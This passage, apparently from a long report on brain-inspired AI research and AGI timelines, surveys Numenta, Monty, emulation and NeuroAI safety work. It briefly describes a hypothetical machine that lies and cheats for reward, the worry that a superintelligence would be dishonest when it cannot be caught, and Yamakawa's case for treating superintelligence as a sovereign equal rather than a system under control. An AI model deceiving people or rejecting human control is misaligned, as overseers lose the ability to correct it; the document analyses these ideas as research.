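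McCaleb told Forbes that transformers probably do only one part of what the brain does, prediction, and that they still lack planning, decision-making and motivation. He and George both doubt that scaling transformers will produce AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed only in part. He expected AGI to need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and did not claim that scaling alone would be enough. McCaleb's examples, like Sutton's criticism, apply less to current agents, which do more than predict text.

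McCaleb and George gave Forbes no date for AGI, and McCaleb's second argument does not depend on one. He thinks people have a better chance of understanding an AI that works like a brain than one that works in an alien way. This is plausible for the broad design, but neuroscientists still can't read most of a mouse's thoughts, while engineers can at least inspect every number in a conventional network.

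### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins stayed with Numenta after George left. In 2023, the company was selling software that used ideas about sparse activity in the brain to run language models faster on ordinary processors. A year later it announced the Thousand Brains Project to build a different kind of AI from scratch, with support from the Gates Foundation. The project has since become an independent non-profit and publishes its code.

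Hawkins's theory is that the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where the sensor is on the object. The project's software, called Monty, has learning modules that act as columns. If a sensor touches a smooth curved surface, the object could be a cup, a bowl or a ball. If the sensor then moves a few centimetres and meets a handle, the module rules out the bowl and the ball, because only its model of a cup has a handle at that position. Several modules touching different parts of the object can identify it sooner by voting.

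Monty avoids catastrophic forgetting within its narrow field by storing each object as a separate model, so learning a new one doesn't overwrite the others. In 2025, the team reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects and their orientation in simulation, and that it learned them quickly and with far less computation than deep networks. The team expects the same principle to extend to abstract ideas, with movement through concepts replacing movement through space, but this is the hardest part of the theory, and the tests on household objects provide no evidence about it.

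The project plans its work around the abilities it wants to add next, such as understanding how objects behave and how they are made up of parts, rather than around a date for AGI. Hawkins has long held that deep networks are not truly intelligent because they don't learn models of the world through movement. The project has kept its direction even though language models have become useful without learning this way.

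### Flapping Airplanes

An American company called Flapping Airplanes borrows much less from the brain. It opened in January 2026 with $180 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Google's venture fund, and aims to train models on far less data. Its founders, Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, treat the brain as proof that this is possible, because people become capable after reading and hearing a tiny fraction of what a large model needs. They don't intend to copy the brain's mechanisms, and would be satisfied with a system somewhere between the brain and today's large models, as a flapping airplane would be between a bird and an airliner. Their proof is incomplete, because a machine might also need an equivalent of what evolution gives children.

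David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, justified the investment by arguing that AGI was two or three research breakthroughs away and that society should fund projects that might take five to ten years. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036. But if a small company found a way in 2027 to learn from a thousandth of the data, larger companies could quickly combine it with their own computing power and reach AGI sooner.

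### China's several routes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has followed brain-inspired research in China since at least 2020, when William Hannas and colleagues described programmes in brain-inspired AI, mapping neural wiring, and brain–computer interfaces. The government's China Brain Project began in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan ($750 million) for its first five years. It centres on basic neuroscience and has two applications, brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

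In a January 2025 report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, CSET documented leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. It argued that China was supporting several routes while American companies concentrated on one, and recommended that the United States broaden its own research. Several of these scientists lead the alternative programmes, which is a reason to discount their doubts somewhat. China's most successful models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's, are transformers, like the leading models elsewhere.

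Two language models from 2025 show how differently Chinese researchers use the word "brain-inspired". In *BriLLM*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the transformer altogether. Their model, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, represents each token as a node in a graph and predicts text by following a signal from node to node. They compare this to how people recall things, and point out that every node has a known meaning, unlike the units in a transformer.

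The first versions had 1 to 2 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens and a prediction length of 32 tokens. Their predictions were about as good as those of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018 with 117 million parameters. The design may also be hard to scale up. A graph of 4,000 nodes has 16 million possible one-way connections, and a graph for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, typical of current models, would have about 1,400 times as many.

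SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, made a more modest change. Its developers took an existing Qwen model, replaced its attention with forms that need less computation, and converted its internal signals into pulses like those of neurons. They then trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, which is few for a modern model, but Alibaba had already trained the original on 18 trillion. SpikingBrain processes very long texts much faster than an ordinary transformer, which is good evidence that ideas from the brain can save computation. But because most of its knowledge came from the original transformer, it gives no evidence that those ideas can replace training on trillions of words.

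### Whole brain emulation

Efforts to emulate an entire brain have already missed one well-known deadline. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. He helped launch the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Long before it ended, the project had shifted from simulating a human brain to providing tools and data for neuroscience.

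Maps of brain wiring have improved greatly since Yamakawa judged neuroscience unready in 2021. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assesses five species of vastly different sizes.

| Species | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Largest detailed wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain (2025) |
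| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain (2024) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre (2025) |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (2024) |

A mouse's brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human's has 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain, at 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up about 1.7 million petabytes, and the connections would still have to be traced.

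A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Scientists have had one for the worm C. elegans for 40 years, but it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the worm's chemistry changes its behaviour. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, now thinks the main difficulty is building working models from the data and validating them. It describes the conversion of brain data into working emulations as "almost non-existent" and has started a competition to encourage it.

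In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain in which every neuron followed the same simple rule and was connected according to a map of the brain's wiring. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and drive the fly to feed. The model reproduced only a reflex, but the result suggests that some behaviour follows from wiring without much further detail.

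Fast progress in AI has given emulation a new purpose. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) brought together people who hope that emulation and brain interfaces could make advanced AI safer. It included sessions on wiring maps and AI safety, and on "lo-fi" emulation, which would imitate a brain's activity and behaviour without reproducing every cell, probably by training a neural network on recordings. That could be much quicker, but nobody could be sure it would behave like the original in situations the recordings did not include, and safety depends on those situations.

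### Which programmes dispute the short forecasts

Astera's leaders and the backers of Flapping Airplanes dispute the main assumption behind most short forecasts, that AGI will grow out of today's methods. They have not shown that AGI is unlikely before 2030, since one of their own breakthroughs could produce it by then. They also made their case in early 2026, when models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and METR had not yet examined Anthropic. In March, a critic could cite exploring an unfamiliar game as something transformers can't do, but by September that example no longer held. Doubts about whether models can learn on the job have held up better.

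Scepticism in these programmes is unsurprising, because their funders and staff already doubted forecasts that large models would soon become AGI. Someone convinced that this will happen in 2028 would be unlikely to spend a billion dollars on recording mouse brains, or to leave a large AI company for a laboratory that pays less. The programmes therefore show that informed people doubt the forecasts, but add little evidence that those people are right.

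Some supporters of emulation have changed their aims the most. They accept that AGI might come soon and now hope to use the brain to make AI safer. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has changed less. It now uses language models in its research and gives more attention to safety, but it has kept its original plan for AGI. China's government has enough money to fund both brain-inspired research and large models, so it can put off choosing between them.

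The Thousand Brains Project and Carboncopies have carried on much as before, because the prospect of AGI arriving soon barely affects their reasons for the work. Hawkins wants to know how the neocortex works, and building an AGI from transformers would not answer that question, though the AGI might help him find out. Supporters of emulation value it because it reproduces a particular brain, which no other kind of AGI would do.

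## How brain-inspired programmes should respond

A programme that models AI on the brain has to plan years of work without knowing whether someone else will build AGI in the meantime. It could continue towards AGI, offer individual ideas to the companies that build large models, turn to safety research, or concentrate on medicine and understanding the brain. It could also use AI to work faster, or hold back research that would bring AGI nearer. A programme can combine most of these, but few have the resources to do them all at once.

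### Continuing towards AGI

Continuing a brain-inspired programme makes sense if large models stall, nobody fixes them by other means, and the programme's researchers can then use what they know about the brain to build a working AGI. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the programme would have a one-in-eight chance of success.

Investors are still funding brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, for brain-inspired models that need far less power than large language models. Pulse 2.0's *Flourish* reports that the research could take five to ten years, which would put its completion between 2031 and 2036. Flourish is also developing memory systems modelled on the hippocampus and hopes to run such technology on low-power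 devices, so it would have something to sell even if another company built AGI first.

Even after a stall, Sutton, LeCun or one of the large companies might find the missing method before a brain-inspired programme does. Supporters can answer that someone should keep working on alternatives in case the main method fails, and that this costs little compared with what the large companies spend. That is a good reason for a donor to fund several such programmes, but a weaker reason to expect any one of them to build AGI.

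A programme that continues should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider. The best candidate is evidence of lasting learning on the job. If a commercial agent became steadily better over its first six months in a job, without its developer retraining it, the main reason to expect progress to stall would no longer hold.

### Supplying single ideas

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) first called for NeuroAI research as a way to speed up AI. A programme can do that without building its own AGI. It has to find a mechanism in the brain that current models lack and that works when engineers put it into an ordinary network.

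Continual learning is the obvious problem for brain-inspired programmes to work on. *NeuroAI Workshop 2027* (2026), a call for papers for a February meeting in Montreal, invites work on how brains adjust their learning to context and what this offers large models that need to keep learning after release. One of the speakers, Blake Richards, co-wrote the NeuroAI paper and works at both Google and McGill University, so a useful idea could easily reach a major AI developer.

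The tests of HRM suggest a reason to doubt brain-inspired designs, since most of its gains came from parts that owed little to the brain. But even a small gain from the brain-inspired parts can be valuable at scale. A method that cut 1% from the cost of a billion-dollar training run would save $10 million, about 20 times Yamakawa's main grant. To show such a gain, a programme has to compare its idea with the best ordinary alternative, using the same amount of computation, and find out which part of the design produced the gain.

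Neuroscientists who want to help in this way should probably do it soon. Suppose the literature contains 200 mechanisms worth trying, two of which would help. A team testing four a year would wait 25 years, on average, for each success. Fifty AI agents each testing one a week would finish the list in a month. By then the scarce contribution would be a description of each mechanism precise enough for a program to implement.

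### Yamakawa's bridge

Yamakawa's idea of a bridge between people and superintelligence doesn't require his programme to build AGI first. Yamakawa (2024), in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), argues as follows:

1. People may be unable to keep superintelligence under control, which would put human survival at risk.
2. Current alignment research treats superintelligence as a tool to control, and this limits what it can achieve.
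3. A superintelligence might also react to its situation with something like pain or discomfort. Moral consistency would then require people to respect its sovereignty and dignity as those of a new species.
4. People and superintelligences should therefore adjust to each other as equals, which he calls "mutual alignment".
5. A human-brain-like AGI could mediate between them, because it would think as people do at close to a superintelligence's speed.
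6. Whoever builds the first AGI, people should therefore be ready to reshape it into a human-brain-like form.

He and his colleagues therefore plan to publish their design information as early as possible. He gives five examples of what the reshaped system could do.

| Role | What the human-brain-like AGI would do |
|---|---|
| Explainer | Act as a simulator from which other superintelligences can learn how people think and behave |
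| Evangelist | Explain to people how those superintelligences reason and what they have concluded among themselves |
| Preserver | Carry on human culture, with values close to ours and a body, perhaps a virtual one |
| Successor | Live on as humanity's offspring, with people's recognition and support |
| Advocate | Argue among superintelligences for humanity's continued existence, and promote people's welfare |

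The plan needs a finished design but not a finished AGI, since the first AGI could do much of the programming. The finished design corresponds to the second of the four milestones Yamakawa set in 2021.

Yamakawa thinks people could trust such a mediator because they could interpret it by comparison with the brain. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers inside an ordinary large model, but each component of a system built to a brain reference architecture corresponds to a population of neurons. If the component for part of the amygdala became active while the system was considering a plan, researchers could look up when that part is active in people, and might suspect fear. He expects this "brain-based interpretability" to extend to pain and empathy, and to help with ordinary alignment research.

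The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that such inferences are weaker than they sound, even in people. Suppose a region is active in 80% of frightened people and 30% of everyone else, and one person in ten is frightened. Seeing activity in that region then raises the probability that a person is frightened from 10% to only 23%. Researchers could do better by looking at many components together, or by disabling one to see what changes, which is far easier in software than in a patient. But they would also have to know that each component does what its biological counterpart does, which is still a hypothesis for most of the brain.

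The reshaping is the weakest step. A company that had just built an AGI would have little reason to convert it to a design nobody had run, and the conversion might reduce its abilities. The company could avoid this risk by having its AGI build a separate human-brain-like system. Even then, a mediator would be useful only if the other superintelligences were willing to listen, and any that were willing could probably learn about people from what people have written.

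In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa asks researchers to consider carefully whether such an intermediary could convey a superintelligence's intentions accurately. He presents the wider research programme as preparation for a world in which people have failed to control superintelligence. The preparation may never be needed if superintelligence takes a century to arrive, if people halt its development, or if somebody finds a way to control it.

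### NeuroAI for AI safety

Other neuroscientists want to make AI systems safer by giving them specific human abilities. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli, Zador and colleagues observe that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. They review eight proposals for transferring such properties to machines.

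The proposals are sorted mainly by a scheme that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous or leave a loophole. Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended. A few proposals instead aim to simulate a mind, in the hope of reproducing all its safety properties together.

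| Proposal | Aim |
|---|---|
| Model the senses closely, find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Train models on recordings of brains and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Simulation |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Simulation |
| Scale up models of human reasoning based on probability | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
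| Train AI through stages that imitate evolution | Specification |
| Work out what the brain's learning rewards and penalises | Specification |
| Use neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI | Assurance |

The first proposal addresses a well-known weakness of neural networks, which can mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers would train a network to predict how real neurons respond to images until it could stand in for the visual system, then use it to study why the visual system is harder to fool.

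How soon AGI arrives affects which of these approaches to try. Interpretability is the best choice if large models may become AGI in a few years, because researchers can apply it to models that others have already built. Neuroscientists have long worked out what cells do by recording, stimulating and disabling them, and in a model they can do all three to every unit. Fine-tuning on brain data could also work on an existing model. Mineault and colleagues expect detailed biophysical simulation to take many years and to use computation very inefficiently, so it suits only a programme that expects AGI much later.

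They prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. That is hard with robustness, because a robot that copes well with unfamiliar rooms is also a better product. But companies will therefore pay for robustness themselves, which leaves neuroscientists free to work on problems with less commercial appeal.

### Giving a machine social drives

Byrnes, who expects AGI to use a learning algorithm like the brain's, has spent years studying what would motivate such a system. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing little, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he says the rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he traces all human desires, including compassion and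 the desire for justice, back to those rewards. A machine with only the learning subsystem could be as capable as a person without having any of these motives.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines a research group that has built such a machine. The machine lies and cheats to get reward, with no concern for people. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers can write any reward function they like, and they ask Byrnes what to put in it.

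He starts with two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about them, and in people it develops into pride and a wish to live up to shared norms. He would leave out the reversed versions that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

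Sympathy alone would be dangerous. A machine that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. A desire for approval should restrain the machine, because it would then take pride in respecting what people want for themselves.

Byrnes worries that the machine might extend its sympathy to the wrong things, neglecting people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also worries that human decency depends on a balance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it. But people also try to live up to the standards of fictional characters, who could never catch them. He leaves the question open, and in a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment-is-hard discourse seems alien* he denies implying that Approval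 Reward would definitely solve the problem.

This work could still matter if AGI grows out of language models, because such an AGI could discover the brain's learning algorithm during its own research, and someone would then need a reward function quickly. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes also expects an account of the social drives to help explain personality and mental health, so the work would have some value even if nobody used it to build AI.

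### Emulating trustworthy people

A faithful emulation of a sensible, kind person would have that person's values without anyone having to write them down. Supporters hope to run copies of trusted people as AGI arrives, or to gradually enhance one copy into a superintelligence. Participants at the Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop also considered building empathy into AI directly, which would be cheaper and faster.

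The strategy requires emulations to exist in time. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, reports that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years, but says only that human emulation might happen in our lifetime. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with a superintelligence's help, a human emulation would take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year. Someone would still have to test the process on mice, then slice, stain and image the human brain. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

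The essay estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, though it was written with the help of an AI model and describes its calculations as rough. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times what a senior professional charges. Spending money now would not help much. Everything the field does before AGI would bring emulation forward by about two weeks if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is 20 years away.

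The copy might also differ from the original. Researchers know much more about how neurons pass on signals than about how the connections between them change over hours and days. Small errors in modelling those changes could alter the copy's character, much as long-term drug use can alter a person's. Researchers could use machine learning to fill such gaps, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that every gap filled this way weakens the reason to expect the copy to have human values.

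Supporters can reply that cost and delay would matter less if governments paused all other AI development until emulations were ready. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* agrees that this is the best case for the strategy, but estimates about a 1% chance that the world agrees on such a pause and emulations prove useful, both together.

### Whether human-likeness makes a system safe

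Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that it would be easier to give an AI human behaviour and values if its design followed the brain. But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, and that an AI that simply copied them would share these traits. They recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

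Byrnes believes that sociopathy results mainly from very weak sympathy and approval rewards. If he is right, a brain can be human in nearly every respect and still lack what makes most people safe to live with. A machine built from an accurate plan of the cortex could lack it too.

A society can cope if one person in a hundred is dangerous, because the other 99 can restrain that person. If a developer makes a million copies of one system, either all of them are dangerous or none are. If they all are, no system with different motives is there to restrain them.

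A better argument, from Astera's founder Jed McCaleb, is that people are more likely to understand an AI that works like a brain. People have a lifetime's practice at noticing when someone is angry, evasive or confused, but they gained it among people roughly as powerful and clever as themselves. Engineers can also test a language model thousands of times, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

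### Understanding the brain and treating disease

Medical research keeps much of its value whoever builds AGI first. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports some progress in understanding and treating addiction and neurodegenerative diseases, and in designing brain–machine interfaces to restore vision. Software that fails in the same way as a patient with a particular brain injury could help such research even if it never becomes an AGI.

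Donors already fund brain models for medical purposes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results. The university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute says the project aims to predict brain dynamics and speed up treatments. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the Paris hospital's open project with Meta and the Université de Montréal, which also aims to improve the treatment of neurological disease.

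A model that predicts brain activity may not explain it. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). But doctors may not always need an explanation. If a model predicts which kind of stimulation will stop a patient's seizures, they can test that stimulation and use it before anyone knows why it works.

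Programmes that aim to explain how the brain works will need data on wiring as well as activity. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a Columbia University-led study that combined a wiring map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information. Google calls the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

Even if AGI arrives in 2028, much of the work in a five-year programme can't be done in a month. Recording 140 hours of a person's brain activity takes 140 hours, and finding out whether a drug delays dementia takes years. An AGI would need such data as much as people do. It could replace software and analysis much more easily than data collection, so a medical programme should collect its data first.

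### Using AI to work faster

AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may help AI in the long term, according to a caption in The Transmitter's interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The short-term help could be large in brain mapping. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting a computer's tracing of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting the tracing of all 86 billion neurons in the brain would take about 300 billion hours. Better software could eliminate most of this work, but mapping would still require slicing the tissue and building the microscopes.

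Suppose a programme has nine years of work left, of which 60% is reading, programming and analysis, and the rest is laboratory work that AI can't speed up. If AI made the first part five times as fast, the whole would take

9 × (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 4.7 years.

Even if AI did that part instantly, the laboratory work would take 3.6 years, so a programme that started in January 2027 could not finish before August 2030. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which already uses language models to extract data from published papers, could gain more than this.

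AI will help the large companies at least as much, because they have more chips and can use new models first. That is a serious objection to a programme that hopes to reach AGI before them, but a medical programme isn't competing with them. It should still be careful about what it automates now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that later AI will supersede most of the intellectual work people do before AGI, so if an analysis can wait until 2029, a better model may do it in an afternoon.

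### Holding work back

Some people think that certain brain research should not go ahead at all. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues:

1. Researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole person.
2. Some of those parts, such as its learning algorithms, help to make people intelligent.
3. AI developers can use these parts without copying the values of the person they came from.
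4. Research towards emulation therefore does harm until it is almost complete, and most projects will never get that far.

The essay is about emulation, but its argument applies at least as well to programmes that look for the brain's algorithms in order to build AGI. The argument depends on the assumptions that AGI would probably wipe out humanity and that the research would make a real difference to when AGI arrives.

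The second assumption is doubtful for small projects. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average. But an average can hide a rare, large effect. If a project had a one in a thousand chance of finding an algorithm that brought AGI forward by three years, the average would also be about a day.

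Withholding some results is more practical than stopping the research. Maps of wiring may be fairly safe to publish because they don't reveal how the brain learns, and the essay against emulation tentatively makes this exception. Byrnes's work on social drives is more about a system's motivations than how it learns. A programme could publish both and think harder before releasing a working learning algorithm. But a large project is hard to keep secret, and another group may publish the same finding a year later.

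This response conflicts with Yamakawa's. He wants to publish the design of a human-brain-like AGI as early as possible, so that it is ready when the first AGI appears. But a design good enough to reshape an AGI may also help someone build one. He could reduce this risk by finishing the design and keeping it private until an AGI exists, but then outsiders could not find its mistakes.

### An illustrative example: a programme due to finish in 2035

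A hypothetical programme starts work in January 2027 and expects to have a brain-inspired AGI at the end of 2035. Its leaders consult two forecasters. One gives a 60% chance that someone else will build AGI before 2030, and the other gives 15%. If nobody does, both forecasters see a 30% chance of AGI between 2030 and the end of 2035. Within each period, they consider every date equally likely.

The table shows how much of its value each response keeps, on average, compared with a world in which nobody else builds AGI by the end of 2035. All the numbers are invented for the example.

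| Response | Assumption | 60% before 2030 | 15% before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue towards AGI | Worthless unless finished before anyone else's AGI | 28% | 60% |
| Continue, with AI's help | The same, but finished in September 2031 | 37% | 78% |
| Design Yamakawa's bridge | Has to be ready before AGI, and takes until the end of 2030 | 38% | 81% |
| Supply single ideas | Equally valuable every year until AGI arrives | 46% | 79% |
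| Collect brain data for medicine | Work done after AGI arrives is worth half as much | 73% | 90% |
| Build a safety tool for existing models | Has to be ready before AGI, and takes one year | 80% | 95% |

The first row is the chance that nobody else has built AGI by the end of 2035, which is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% for one forecaster and 0.85 × 0.7 = 60% for the other. The medical data and the safety tool keep most of their value in both cases, because the data remain useful after AGI and the tool is ready early. Emulation would score lower than any row in the table, because a human emulation is unlikely even by 2035.

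These percentages don't show which response starts out worth the most. Under the 60% forecast, continuing is the better choice if its result, allowing for the chance of failure, is worth more than 2.9 times as much as the safety tool. Under the 15% forecast, the threshold is 1.6 times. Someone who thinks a brain-inspired AGI would be far safer than any other kind could reasonably continue under either forecast.

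The case for holding back also depends on the forecast. If large models become AGI in 2028, withholding an algorithm that the programme would have found in 2033 wouldn't delay it. If large models stall, the programme's algorithm might be what is needed to reach AGI. Its leaders would then have the most reason to continue, but also to stop if they think AGI is dangerous.

The programme's leaders can leave some of these decisions until after January 2027. Anatomical data is useful for medicine, for the bridge and for the original plan, so the programme could spend two years collecting it while a few staff build the safety tool. By 2029, the leaders would know whether commercial agents had begun to learn on the job. If they had not, the programme could return to its original plan with much of the anatomical data already collected.
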